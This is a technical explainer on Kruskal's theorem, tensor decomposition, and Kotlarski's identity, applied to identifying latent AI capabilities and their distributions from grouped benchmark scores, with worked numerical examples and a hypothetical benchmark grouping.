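The eigenvectors are (4, 1) and (1, 4). Rescaling each so that its entries sum to 1 gives (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8), the pass and fail rates of the two classes on test 1. The eigenvalues, 4 and 0.25, are the two classes' odds of passing test 3. We recovered these rates and odds without knowing which class any model belongs to.

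The method fails if two columns of $C$ are proportional. Suppose that both columns of $C$ in the small example are (1, 2). Then $T_2$ is twice $T_1$, and $T_2T_1^{-1}$ doubles every vector, so every vector is an eigenvector and the eigenvectors don't identify the columns of $A$. Any other method would fail too, because we could replace the columns of $A$ by (1, 0) and (0, 1), and those of $B$ by (1, 1) and (0, 1), and get exactly the same two slices. This replacement would not have worked in the original example, because it can only produce slices whose top two entries are equal, and the top row of $T_2$ was (1, 2).

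When there are more components, the slices may still determine some of them. Suppose there are three, and only two have proportional columns in $C$. The slices still determine the third component, as Rhodes (2013) shows in *A Concise Proof of Kruskal's Theorem on Tensor Decomposition*. For the other two, the slices determine only the plane that contains both columns of $A$, not the columns themselves.

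When there are more than two slices, it is best not to pick two of them directly. Columns of $C$ such as (1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 2) are not proportional, but they have the same entries in the first two slices. *Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization* (Sivan, 2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to use two random weighted sums of all the slices instead. The eigenvalues are then different with probability 1, unless two columns of $C$ are proportional.

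### Kruskal rank and the theorem

Simultaneous diagonalisation requires $A$ and $B$ to have at least as many rows as there are components. For benchmarks, two groups would each need at least as many channels as there are factors. Kruskal's theorem does not require this, but it requires a stricter kind of rank.

A set of columns is linearly independent if none of them is a weighted sum of the others. The ordinary rank of a matrix is the size of its largest independent set of columns. The Kruskal rank is the largest $k$ such that every set of $k$ columns is independent. Consider a matrix with these four columns:

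(1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1), (1, 1, 0)

The first three columns are independent, so the ordinary rank is 3. But (1, 1, 0) is the sum of (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so those three columns are dependent. Since no two columns are proportional, the Kruskal rank is 2. If the last column were (1, 1, 1) instead, both ranks would be 3.

If this were a table of loadings, with one column per factor, raising the fourth factor by one unit would change the three scores exactly as raising the first and second factors by one unit each would. Two proportional columns reduce the Kruskal rank to 1, whatever the other columns are. A column of zeros, meaning that no channel in the group responds to that factor, reduces it to 0.

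Suppose an array is a sum of $R$ components, and the Kruskal ranks of the three matrices are $k_A$, $k_B$ and $k_C$. Kruskal proved that if

$$k_A + k_B + k_C \ge 2R + 2$$

then the array has rank $R$, so that no shorter sum exists, and the decomposition is essentially unique.

The table of test results has two components and each Kruskal rank is 2, so the sum is 6, the minimum the theorem requires. In the example with proportional columns, the sum was only 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. With a single component, no Kruskal rank can exceed 1, so the sum is at most 3, below the required 4. The decomposition is still essentially unique, because every nonzero row of every slice is proportional to $b$, and we can read off $a$ and $c$ in the same way.

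The other matrices can make up for a shortage in one. Four components need a sum of 10, which could be 4 + 4 + 2 or 4 + 3 + 3. Five components need 12, which three matrices with four rows each can supply as 4 + 4 + 4, so three groups of four channels can be enough for five factors. Landsberg notes that when each matrix has $n$ rows, uniqueness is easy to see for $n$ components, and Kruskal's theorem extends it to $3n/2 - 1$. For example, matrices with ten rows each allow up to 14 components.

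### How the proof works

Kruskal's own proof was long and hard to follow. Rhodes gives a shorter one, which deletes components until simultaneous diagonalisation applies.

Suppose there are five components, and each of the three matrices has four rows and a Kruskal rank of 4. Diagonalisation does not apply directly, because no matrix has five independent columns. We want to show that any list of five components with the same sum is the same list.

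Multiplying an array along one index by a suitable matrix turns a chosen column into zeros, which deletes its component. Rhodes deletes one component of the original list through $A$ and another through $B$, then deletes two components of the rival list through that list's version of $C$. Each multiplication applies to the whole array, so the two lists still have the same sum. Rhodes chooses the deletions so that three components remain in each list.

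The three remaining columns of $A$ are independent, and so are those of $B$, so diagonalisation now applies. It matches at least one column of $A$ with a column in the rival list, up to adding a multiple of the column that Rhodes deleted from $A$. Repeating the argument with a different deletion shows that this multiple is zero.

Once the lists share a column, another multiplication removes that component from both. This leaves four components, and the three matrices have Kruskal ranks of at least 3, 4 and 4. Two of the matrices now have full column rank, so diagonalisation matches their columns, and repeating the argument along the other indices matches the rest. With more components, it may take several rounds before two matrices have full column rank.

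This also explains the number $2R+2$. Kruskal's condition is equivalent to requiring that the three Kruskal ranks fall short of $R$ by at most $R-2$ in total. In the example each falls short by 1, and the total of 3 is exactly the limit. A larger shortfall would force more deletions, and the remaining columns of $C$ might all be proportional, which would make diagonalisation fail.

### Weaker conditions and faster methods

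Kruskal's condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not always necessary. Lovitz and Petrov (2023), in *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, found a weaker sufficient condition that uses ordinary ranks instead of Kruskal ranks. The decomposition is unique if, for every set $S$ of two or more components, the three ranks of the matching columns of $A$, $B$ and $C$ sum to at least $2|S|+2$, where $|S|$ is the number of components in $S$.

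For example, let $A$ be the earlier matrix with columns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Let $B$ be the 4 × 4 identity matrix, and let $C$ be the same as $A$ except that its last column is (1, 1, 1). The Kruskal ranks are 2, 4 and 3. Their sum is 9, one less than Kruskal's theorem needs for four components. But the weaker condition holds:

| Components in the set | Rank in A | Rank in B | Rank in C | Sum | Needed |
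|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any two | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| First, second and fourth | 2 | 3 | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Any other three | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| All four | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

The decomposition is therefore unique after all. Still, no theorem that uses only the sum of the Kruskal ranks can guarantee uniqueness from a smaller sum than Kruskal's theorem requires. Lovitz and Petrov cite a result by Harm Derksen that some arrays with a sum of $2R+1$ have more than one decomposition.

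Some arrays that need three components are limits of arrays that need only two, so two components can fit them as closely as one likes. Taveira Blomenhofer and Lovitz (2026), in *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions*, prove that arrays with fewer components cannot come arbitrarily close to an array that meets Kruskal's condition.

Kruskal's theorem guarantees that there is only one decomposition but does not give a way to find it. Bhargava and colleagues gave a constructive proof, but the running time of their method grows very quickly with the smallest Kruskal rank. Sivan then found a method whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the array's size, which settled a question posed in 2014. Sivan also notes that checking Kruskal's condition is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for all large matrices, whereas the condition of Lovitz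 and Petrov is quick to check. This difficulty matters less for benchmarks, since five factors have only 26 subsets of two or more. A bigger practical problem is that these methods assume an exact array, while real data give only a noisy one.

### Hidden classes and many tests

The two-class example is a special case of the models in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables*, by Allman, Matias and Rhodes. With $R$ hidden classes, each class contributes one component, which is its share of the population multiplied by its three lists of probabilities, one for each observed variable. The probabilities in each list must sum to 1, so the lists cannot be rescaled. Only the order of the classes remains undetermined, so we cannot tell from the data which class is which. Guo and colleagues describe extra assumptions that would settle this, for example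 that a particular observed variable is higher on average in one class than in another.

Three pass-fail tests can separate only two classes in this way. Each test has two possible results, so its Kruskal rank is at most 2 and the sum is at most 6. Allman and colleagues raise this limit by merging tests. Two merged tests form one variable with four possible values: pass-pass, pass-fail, fail-pass and fail-fail. If five tests are merged into groups of two, two and one, the groups have 4, 4 and 2 possible values. The Kruskal ranks can then sum to 10, which is enough for four classes.

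In general, $2\lceil\log_2 R\rceil + 1$ pass-fail tests are enough for $R$ classes, where the brackets mean rounding up. For example, 9 tests are enough for 16 classes, and 21 are enough for 1,000.

Merging tests can do better than treating each one as a separate index. *On the uniqueness of multilinear decomposition of N-way arrays* (Sidiropoulos and Bro, 2000) extends Kruskal's theorem to arrays with more than three indices. With $m$ indices, it requires the Kruskal ranks to sum to at least $2R+m-1$. For four classes and five pass-fail tests, the required sum is 12, but the ranks can sum to at most 10.

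These results hold for almost all populations, but not every one. In the two-class example, suppose the pass rates on test 3 could be any two numbers between 0 and 1, so that each pair of rates is a point in a square. If the two rates are equal, the columns of $C$ are proportional and the classes can't be recovered. These points form the diagonal of the square, which has no area, so a point chosen at random would miss it with probability 1. Allman and colleagues call this generic identifiability. Similarly, in more complicated cases, the Kruskal ranks fall below their maximum only if certain polynomials in the probabilities are zero, and the solutions take up no volume.

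For benchmarks, however, the exceptions can be realistic, because pass rates are not chosen at random. If a test is unrelated to the difference between two classes, their pass rates on it will be exactly equal, and a benchmark that does not require coding may have a loading of exactly zero on coding skill. A generic result does not cover such cases, so one has to check the Kruskal ranks themselves.

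Identification can fail for nearly every population even when the data supply more independent numbers than there are unknowns. Allman and colleagues describe an example from the statistician Leo Goodman, with three classes and four pass-fail tests. There are 14 unknowns: 12 pass rates and the shares of two classes, which determine the third share. The four tests have 16 possible combinations of results, whose probabilities sum to 1, so the data supply 15 independent numbers. But as the unknowns vary, the probabilities they produce fill only 13 dimensions, so infinitely many sets of unknowns typically give the same data. Merging the tests into groups of two, one and one gives Kruskal ranks of at most 3, 2 and 2. Their sum is therefore at most 7, one short of the 8 that three classes need, and a fifth test would raise that maximum to 8.

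Even when the dimensions do match, there may be several separate solutions, and counting unknowns would not reveal them. Kruskal's theorem excludes these too.

Allman and colleagues assume throughout that the number of classes is known. When Kruskal's condition holds, no smaller number of classes can explain the data, but a larger number always can. For instance, one could split the strong models into two classes of 50 with identical pass rates. The researcher chooses to prefer the fewest classes.

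The method also works for scores that vary continuously. Allman and colleagues divide the range of scores into intervals, which turns each score into a variable with a limited number of values. Three scores are then enough for any known number of classes, as long as no class's distribution on any of the three is a weighted sum of the other classes' distributions. A block of several scores can take the place of each score. Scores in different blocks must be independent within each class, but scores in the same block may be related in any way, just as errors may be within a group of benchmarks. The hidden variable must still consist of separate classes. For capabilities that vary continuously, Hu therefore applies Kruskal's theorem to a different array, made from averages of products of three scores.

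## How could three groups of benchmarks reveal what none measures cleanly?

Hu's array of averaged products makes it possible to recover the loadings even when capabilities vary continuously.

### Multiplying one score from each group

We first subtract each benchmark's average across models from its scores. For each choice of three benchmarks, one from each group, we then multiply each model's three adjusted scores together and average the products over all models. This average is a third-order cross-moment. Three groups of four benchmarks have 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cross-moments, which form the array.

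Suppose a fifth of models are two units above average in mathematics and the rest are half a unit below. The variance of this skill is 1, and its third moment, the average of its cube, is 0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 0.125 = 1.5. If three benchmarks from different groups measure only mathematics, with loadings of 6, 3 and 2, their cross-moment is 6 × 3 × 2 × 1.5 = 54.

Errors do not change this number. If $m$ is a model's mathematical skill, the product of its scores is

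$$(6m+e_1)(3m+e_2)(2m+e_3)$$

Multiplying this out gives eight terms. One is $36m^3$, and each of the others contains at least one error, such as $18m^2e_3$ and $6m\,e_2e_3$. Hu assumes that each group's errors average zero whatever the values of the factors and the other groups' errors. So $e_3$ averages zero for any given values of $m$ and $e_2$, and therefore so do $18m^2e_3$ and $6m\,e_2e_3$. The other five terms average zero for the same reason.

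Each product takes only one score from each group, so it never multiplies two errors from the same group, and those errors can be correlated in any way. If four benchmarks in a group share a question archive and a leak raises all four scores, the covariances among the four will be misleading, but the method does not use them. The leak does no harm as long as it is unrelated to the capabilities and to the errors in the other groups. Because errors within a group may be correlated, one cannot split it to obtain more groups, as Hu notes. Twelve benchmarks built from one archive therefore count as a single group.

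An older method, from *Beyond CCA* (Podosinnikova, Bach and Lacoste-Julien, 2016), needs only two groups. It also allows any correlation among the errors within a group, and it recovers the loadings if at most one factor is normally distributed. Two groups of five benchmarks can be enough for five factors. But its third-order products take two scores from one group and one from the other, so they do multiply errors from the same group. The method removes these terms by assuming that the errors are completely independent of the factors.

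Percentage scores violate that assumption because the size of their error depends on the model's skill, even though the error averages zero at every skill level. On a test with 100 questions, chance typically moves a score by about 5 points if the model's true accuracy is 50%, but by only 3 points if it is 90%. This doesn't affect Hu's loadings, because no product contains the square of an error. The third group also makes it possible to recover more factors than there are benchmarks in any one group. With only two groups, each needs at least as many benchmarks as there are factors.

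### From the array to the loadings

With $L$ factors, Hu shows that the cross-moment of benchmark $i$ in group 1, benchmark $u$ in group 2 and benchmark $v$ in group 3 is

$$E(X^1_i X^2_u X^3_v)=\sum_{l=1}^{L} m^1_{il}\,m^2_{ul}\,m^3_{vl}\,E[(X^*_l)^3]$$

Each factor contributes the product of its three loadings and its own third moment to each entry of the array. The array therefore has a CP decomposition with one component for each of the $L$ factors, whose vectors are the columns of the three loading matrices. Hu's Lemma 1 applies Kruskal's theorem to show that if the Kruskal ranks of these matrices sum to at least $2L+2$, only one set of loadings fits the array, apart from the order and scale of the factors.

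This removes the rotation problem. Suppose each group contains one mathematics benchmark and one coding benchmark, all with loadings of 1, and the two skills are independent with third moments of 1.5. Then the cross-moment of three mathematics benchmarks is 1.5, and the cross-moment of one mathematics and two coding benchmarks is 0. The rival description from earlier, in which every loading is 0.71 except coding's −0.71 on the contrast, fits the covariances but not these cross-moments. If general ability and the contrast have third moments $p$ and $q$, the formula gives $0.35(p+q)$ for both cross-moments, because the two minus signs cancel, and no choice of $p$ and $q$ makes that expression equal both 1.5 and 0.

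Like any CP decomposition, this one leaves the scale of each factor's loadings undetermined in each group separately. We can use the array to find that one benchmark responds to coding twice as strongly as another in its group, but not to compare benchmarks in different groups. If the factors are uncorrelated, we can make those comparisons from the covariances between groups, using the same calculation that gave loadings of 6, 3 and 2 from 18, 12 and 6.

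### How many capabilities can the groups support?

A group's Kruskal rank cannot exceed the number of benchmarks in it or the number of capabilities. The ranks of three groups of four benchmarks can therefore sum to at most 12, which is exactly what Kruskal's condition requires for five capabilities. Three groups of three can reach only 9, which is enough for three capabilities, which require 8, but not for four, which require 10.

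A better theorem would not make the fourth capability identifiable. *On generic identifiability of 3-tensors of small rank* (Chiantini and Ottaviani, 2011) shows that a typical 3 × 3 × 3 array with four components has infinitely many decompositions. A typical 4 × 4 × 4 array has one decomposition with five components and exactly two with six, if complex numbers are allowed. For larger groups, Kruskal's limit is lower than necessary. With three groups of eight, his theorem guarantees a unique decomposition for at most 11 components, whereas Chiantini and Ottaviani prove that almost all sums of up to 22 components have one. Because their result covers almost all sums rather than every sum, those with loadings of exactly zero could be exceptions.

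Hu's Corollary 1 turns the condition into a simple limit on the number of factors:

$$L \le \frac{K_1+K_2+K_3}{2}-1$$

where $K_1$, $K_2$ and $K_3$ are the numbers of benchmarks in the groups. As printed, this is too generous when the groups are uneven. Groups of 10, 1 and 1 would allow 12/2 − 1 = 5 factors. But with five factors their Kruskal ranks are at most 5, 1 and 1, and the sum is 7 instead of the required 12. The array in this case is just a list of ten numbers, which a single factor can always reproduce. The limit is right only if each $K$ counts for no more than $L$, and Chiantini and Ottaviani state Kruskal's result with this cap.

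The corollary also assumes that a loading matrix of full rank has the largest possible Kruskal rank. The earlier matrix with columns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) is a counterexample. Neither problem affects Lemma 1, which uses the Kruskal ranks themselves.

### What each group must contain

When there are two or more factors, each group must have a Kruskal rank of at least 2, because the other two groups can contribute at most $2L$ to the required $2L+2$. Each group therefore needs at least two benchmarks, and for every pair of capabilities, those benchmarks must differ in how strongly they respond to one relative to the other. If every benchmark in a group responds twice as strongly to reasoning as to coding, the group cannot separate the two, and the rotation problem returns for that pair.

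The weaker condition of Lovitz and Petrov does not relax this requirement. For any two components, it requires three ranks to sum to 6, and each rank is at most 2, so all three must equal 2.

A capability that has no effect on any benchmark in a group gives that group a column of zeros and a Kruskal rank of 0. What happens then depends on how many groups do respond to the capability:

- If only one group responds to it, it counts as part of that group's error. This is harmless if it is unrelated to the other capabilities.
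- If two groups respond to it, it still drops out of the array, because every product includes a score from the third group. The other loadings may still be recoverable, but the two groups now have a shared error, which Hu's assumptions forbid.

The groups need to cover the same range of capabilities but differ in where their benchmarks come from. Sorting benchmarks by subject would make the method fail, because a mathematics group, a coding group and a vision group would each miss most of those capabilities.

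The benchmarks don't have to be pure either; each can respond to more than one capability. Suppose again that three groups of four benchmarks measure five capabilities. Kruskal's condition then requires every four columns in each group to be linearly independent. If a benchmark responded to only one capability, the columns for the other four would all have a zero in its row. Only three entries in each of those columns could be nonzero, and four such columns are always dependent. Kruskal's condition therefore requires every benchmark to respond to at least two capabilities. Lovitz and Petrov's condition can hold with one or two pure benchmarks, but a group of four pure benchmarks would miss at least one of the five capabilities.

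### Capabilities with no third moment

The formula multiplies each factor's component by the factor's third moment. If a factor is symmetrically distributed, its third moment is zero, and it disappears from the array however strongly it affects benchmark scores. This happens, for example, when a factor is normally distributed or splits models into two equal groups.

How lopsided a capability's distribution is across models can change over time. Suppose each model either has a skill (1) or lacks it (0). When 10% of models have it, the average cubed deviation from the mean is 0.1 × 0.9³ − 0.9 × 0.1³ = 0.072. The average is 0 when half of them have it and −0.072 when 90% do. The method could recover this skill's loadings when the skill was rare or common, but not when exactly half the models had it. Near that point, the component might be too faint to detect in a finite sample.

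Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik (2025), in *Beyond independent component analysis*, study a simpler problem in which the scores have no errors and there are as many scores as factors. Third moments then determine the loadings as long as at most one factor has a third moment of zero, as a symmetric factor does. Once the other factors are known, the last one is the part of the scores that is uncorrelated with them. Hu's Lemma 1 makes no exception for a single factor with a third moment of zero.

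### Capabilities that rise together

The formula also leaves out products of different factors, such as the square of one skill times another. To justify this, Hu assumes that the value of one factor gives no information about the average squares and products of the others. Ordinary correlation between skills violates this assumption. Suppose coding skill $c$ has a third moment of 1.5 and models with coding skill $c$ have an average mathematical skill of $0.6c$. The average of $c^2m$ is then 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, but it would be 0 under the assumption. The correlation produces this nonzero average because the distribution of coding skill is lopsided, which is also why coding is visible in the array.

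Some correlated skills do satisfy the assumption, but they are peculiar. Here is a population of 100 models:

| Mathematics | Coding | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | 48 |
| 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | −1 | 12 |
| −1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 2 | 4 |

The two skills have a correlation of 0.3, yet the average square of either is 1.6 whatever the value of the other. There is no obvious reason why real capabilities would balance in this way. Hu's extension for correlated factors changes only how one recovers their distribution. It keeps the assumption needed to recover the loadings, so it covers populations like this one but not ordinary correlation.

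Ribot and colleagues looked for the weakest condition that would still work in their error-free setting. They found that knowing one factor must not help predict the average of any other. This is weaker than full independence because it allows, for instance, two skills to vary more widely among the same models, but it still implies that the skills are uncorrelated. If even one pair of factors breaks the condition, moments of any single order, including the third, generally no longer determine the loadings.

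AI benchmark scores are strongly correlated. Kearns reports that the average correlation between tests was 0.56 in Burnell and Hao's data and 0.73 in Ilić and Gignac's. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports an analysis of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks, in which one factor explained 75% of the variance and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on it. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a general factor, and suggests that if several factors were fitted to its leaderboard data, the correlations between them would probably approach 1. Mixing old and new models accounts for some of this, but the underlying capabilities are very likely correlated too.

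### A general factor plus independent parts

One way out is to model each capability as the sum of a general factor and a specific part, and to assume that the general factor and all the specific parts are independent and have asymmetric distributions. Mathematics and coding are still correlated, because both contain the general factor, but the new factors satisfy Hu's assumption.

*AI Cartography* (2026) describes a related structure, the bifactor model, which has a general factor and an uncorrelated specific factor for each benchmark. It cautions that real capabilities are unlikely to be uncorrelated. Hu's method would also treat a factor specific to one benchmark as error, so here each specific part has to belong to a capability that all three groups test.

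The new description has one more factor than there are capabilities, and the extra column of loadings, for the general factor, is always a weighted sum of the other columns. If a benchmark has loadings of 4 on mathematics and 2 on coding, and each capability contains one unit of the general factor, the benchmark's loading on the general factor is 4 + 2 = 6. Because of this dependence, no group's Kruskal rank can exceed the number of capabilities, however many benchmarks the group has.

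| Correlated capabilities | Factors | Largest sum of Kruskal ranks | Sum required |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 9 | 10 |
| 4 | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 6 | 15 | 14 |

With two or three capabilities, the array cannot determine the loadings. The case of three reduces to a 3 × 3 × 3 array with four components, which Chiantini and Ottaviani showed to have infinitely many decompositions. Larger groups of benchmarks would not help. Oddly, the loadings can be determined only when there are at least four correlated capabilities.

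Four capabilities is the tightest case, and it works only if all four contain the general factor. If vision did not contain it, the general column would be a weighted sum of just three others. Those four columns would then be linearly dependent, and each group's Kruskal rank would fall to 3.

The decomposition also does not label the columns. With four capabilities, each of the five columns is a weighted sum of the other four, so in principle any of them could be the general one. But if all loadings are positive and every capability rises with the general factor, only the general column is a weighted sum of the others with all weights positive.

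No extra factor is needed if the correlations arise because one capability supports another, as in the hierarchy that Jin and colleagues proposed. Suppose mathematics is 0.6 times reading plus an independent part. Reading and that independent part are then the only two factors, and two benchmarks in each group can be enough. The recovered loadings on reading include its indirect effect through mathematics. For example, if a benchmark has loadings of 1 on reading and 5 on mathematics, its recovered loading on reading would be 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.

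Both descriptions still assume that the remaining parts are independent. If mathematics and coding share something that neither a general factor nor a chain of support explains, the description must include another factor, which raises the required sum by 2.

### The closest existing use

A literature search found no study that applies Hu's full method to AI scores. Factor analyses of benchmarks generally use covariances, as *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) does to look for skills shared by many tasks.

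The most closely related work, *CARE* (Zhao, Shin and colleagues, 2026), concerns AI judges instead of benchmarks. It addresses the problem that several judges may share a bias, such as a preference for long answers, which averaging their scores does not remove. The units are the answers being judged, not AI models. In the version closest to Hu's, each answer is either good or bad, and a confounder such as wordiness is either present or absent, which gives four hidden classes of answers.

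Zhao and colleagues first estimate which judges' scores remain related once the hidden variables are held fixed. They use this to sort the judges into three groups whose scores are independent within each class, and then average products of three scores, one from each group. These averages form a three-way array, and its CP decomposition gives the average score each judge gives to answers in each class and the share of answers in each class.

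It does not identify which classes contain the good answers. By default, the researchers assume that quality is the strongest influence the judges share, though a small set of human ratings can replace this assumption. They use a different method, based on covariances, when all variables are normally distributed, because third moments are then useless. Across 12 public datasets, their methods reduced error by up to 26.8% compared with existing ways of combining judges.

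This is encouraging evidence that grouping sources of scores can help, but it does not test Hu's method on capabilities. The hidden variables here are classes, so skewness and correlation between continuous factors do not raise the same difficulties. The groups are also inferred from the data, whereas Hu takes them as given.

### A hypothetical design

One could group the benchmarks by origin. In a design meant to identify a general factor and four specific parts, the first group contains benchmarks from OpenAI. The second contains benchmarks from the data company Scale AI, which made Humanity's Last Exam with the Center for AI Safety. The third contains four categories of LiveBench, a collection of tests whose makers regularly replace the questions.

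| Specific part | OpenAI | Scale AI | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | FrontierScience | Humanity's Last Exam | Reasoning |
| Coding | SWE-Lancer | SWE-Bench Pro | Coding |
| Tool use | BrowseComp | MCP Atlas | Agentic coding |
| Following instructions | HealthBench | MultiChallenge | Instruction following |

The rows are guesses about what each benchmark mainly measures, but they don't have to be exact for the method to work. Agentic coding, for example, surely draws on coding as well as tool use. If every benchmark responds to the general factor and to the specific part in its row, each group can have a Kruskal rank of 4. The three ranks then add up to 12, the minimum that satisfies Kruskal's condition for five factors.

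The design has no margin for error, so one wrong guess about which skills a benchmark depends on could make it fail. If HealthBench, which tests conversations about health, and the other OpenAI benchmarks turned out not to depend on the specific skill of following instructions, that group would have a column of zeros. Medical knowledge would probably matter only in the OpenAI group, so it could count as that group's error. Specialist scientific knowledge is harder to handle because it may help with both FrontierScience and Humanity's Last Exam, which are in different groups.

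Grouping benchmarks by origin also deals only with errors that come from a benchmark's maker. If the same AI judge marks answers in two groups, those groups may still share errors.

The design also needs scores for the same units in all three groups. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that knowledge benchmarks usually score a model alone, while agentic benchmarks score a model together with its scaffold, the software that lets it use tools and recover from mistakes. Researchers would have to choose one scaffold for each model and keep it fixed. Even then, a good scaffold could raise scores on BrowseComp, MCP Atlas and agentic coding together, so the recovered "tool use" factor would partly measure the scaffold.

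## How does Kotlarski's identity recover the spread of a capability?

The loadings describe how benchmarks respond to capabilities, but not how the capabilities vary across models. Most models might have similar coding skill, for example, or a few might be far ahead of the rest. The second half of Hu's argument recovers each factor's distribution by constructing pairs of noisy scores that share only that factor.

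### What a second score adds

Start with two scores that measure one capability $X$, each with its own error:

$$X_1 = X + e_1,\qquad X_2 = X + e_2$$

One score per model is not enough to separate capability from error. Suppose models score −3, −1, +1 or +3 points from the average on a test, each equally often. Capabilities 2 points above or below average, with errors of 1 point either way, could produce these scores, but so could capabilities 1 point above or below average, with errors of 2 points either way.

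A second test with independent errors distinguishes the two cases. The errors contribute nothing to the covariance, so $\mathrm{cov}(X_1,X_2)$ is the variance of $X$, which is 4 if capabilities are 2 points either side of the mean and 1 if they are 1 point either side.

Products of three scores reveal lopsidedness. If the capability and both errors average zero, then

$$E[X_1^2X_2]=E[X^3]$$

Multiplying out the left side gives $X^3$ plus terms that average zero. One of these is $Xe_1^2$. If the size of the error is unrelated to the capability, the average of this term is the average of $X$ times the average of $e_1^2$, which is zero because $X$ averages zero.

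For the fourth moment, we have to subtract something:

$$E[X_1^3X_2]=E[X^4]+3\,\mathrm{var}(X)\,\mathrm{var}(e_1)$$

In the example with capabilities 2 points above or below average, $X_1$ has a variance of 5 and the covariance is 4, so the error has a variance of 1. The average of $X_1^3X_2$ is 28, and subtracting 3 × 4 × 1 leaves 16. This equals the square of the capability's variance, which is possible only if every model is equally far from the average. We can therefore tell from the two tests that the capability takes just two values.

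### The formula, step by step

Kotlarski's identity recovers the whole distribution at once, instead of one moment at a time. It uses the characteristic function,

$$\phi_X(t)=E[e^{itX}]=E[\cos(tX)]+i\,E[\sin(tX)]$$

where $i$ is the square root of −1. For each number $t$, we multiply every model's capability by $t$, take the cosine and sine, and average over models. If $X$ is +2 or −2 equally often, the sines cancel and $\phi_X(t)=\cos 2t$. If $X$ is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, then $\phi_X(t)=e^{-\sigma^2t^2/2}$. Small values of $t$ reflect the overall spread of a distribution, and large values reflect its finer detail.

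No two distributions have the same characteristic function, and every characteristic function equals 1 at $t=0$. When two quantities are independent, the characteristic function of their sum is the product of their own:

$$E[e^{isX_2}]=\phi_X(s)\,\phi_{e_2}(s)$$

If we knew how the errors were distributed, we could divide by $\phi_{e_2}$ and be done. Since we don't, we use the other score to make $\phi_{e_2}$ cancel. Multiplying by $X_1$ before averaging gives

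$$E[X_1e^{isX_2}]=E[Xe^{isX}]\,\phi_{e_2}(s)$$

because $e_1$ averages zero and drops out. Dividing this equation by the previous one removes $\phi_{e_2}$ and leaves $E[Xe^{isX}]/\phi_X(s)$. The derivative of $\phi_X$ is $\phi_X'(s)=i\,E[Xe^{isX}]$, so

$$\frac{i\,E[X_1e^{isX_2}]}{E[e^{isX_2}]}=\frac{\phi_X'(s)}{\phi_X(s)}$$

The right side is the slope of the logarithm of $\phi_X$, and the left side contains only observed scores. Adding up the slopes from 0 to $t$, and then undoing the logarithm, gives Kotlarski's identity:

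$$\phi_X(t)=\exp\left(\int_0^t\frac{i\,E[X_1e^{isX_2}]}{E[e^{isX_2}]}\,ds\right)$$

When $X$ is normal with variance $\sigma^2$, the fraction is $-\sigma^2s$ and the integral is $-\sigma^2t^2/2$, which gives the right characteristic function. The inverse Fourier transform turns a characteristic function back into a distribution. Dividing each score's characteristic function by $\phi_X$ gives the characteristic function of that score's error, and the same transform then gives the error's distribution.

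Kotlarski proved the underlying result in *On Characterizing the Gamma and the Normal Distribution* (1967), as a lemma about three independent quantities. His proof showed that only one set of distributions fits, apart from a shift, but did not give this formula. *Inference based on Kotlarski's Identity* (Kato, Sasaki and Ura, 2018) states the formula and describes its use in economics, where researchers have applied it to auctions and incomes since the late 1990s.

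### What the formula requires

The usual statement assumes that $X$, $e_1$ and $e_2$ are all independent, but the derivation only needs $e_2$ to be independent of $X$ and $e_1$ to average zero whatever the values of $X$ and $e_2$. *Identification of Unobservables in Observations* (2022) uses a similar relaxation with the roles of the two errors swapped. Independence between the errors is harder to defend. *The Measurement Revolution* (2026) calls this assumption the main problem when researchers treat the outputs of different AI models or prompts as repeated measurements of the same thing.

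We must also fix the mean of one error, because adding 5 to every capability and subtracting 5 from both errors would leave the scores unchanged. We lose nothing by fixing it, since we measure capabilities relative to the average model.

The last condition is that the denominator, $E[e^{isX_2}]$, is never zero. The example with capabilities of 2 points either way violates it, since $\cos 2t$ reaches zero when $t$ is about 0.79, and the integral cannot continue past that point. Kotlarski gave an example in which zeros make recovery impossible. In it, the characteristic functions of both errors are zero for every $t$ beyond 1, so the errors remove all finer detail. Two different distributions of the common quantity, one continuous and one confined to separate values, then produce exactly the same distribution of score pairs.

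Isolated zeros are much less serious. *Some Extensions of a Lemma of Kotlarski* (Evdokimov and White, 2011) shows that $\phi_X$ may have any zeros and $\phi_{e_2}$ may have isolated ones. $\phi_{e_1}$ may also have zeros, as long as its slope is not zero at the same points. Near such a point the function is almost a straight line, so we can continue it on the other side with the same slope.

If the slope is zero too, the continuation may be ambiguous. The functions $(1-s)^2$ and $(1-s)|1-s|$ are equal up to $s=1$ and have opposite signs after it, but the ratio of slope to value is the same for both. The method uses only this ratio, so it cannot distinguish them, although higher derivatives sometimes can.

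Evdokimov and White also prove that no condition on zeros is needed if large values of $e_1$ are rare enough, with tails no thicker than those of an exponential distribution. Percentage scores meet this requirement because an error in a score between 0 and 100 can't be arbitrarily large. The independence assumption is therefore a much bigger concern for benchmarks than zeros are.

The original condition allows some non-constant distributions with a limited range, although Franguridi and Moon (2025) write in *Kotlarski's lemma for dyadic models* that it rules them all out. For example, if a fifth of models are two units above average and the rest are half a unit below, the characteristic function stays at least 0.6 away from zero.

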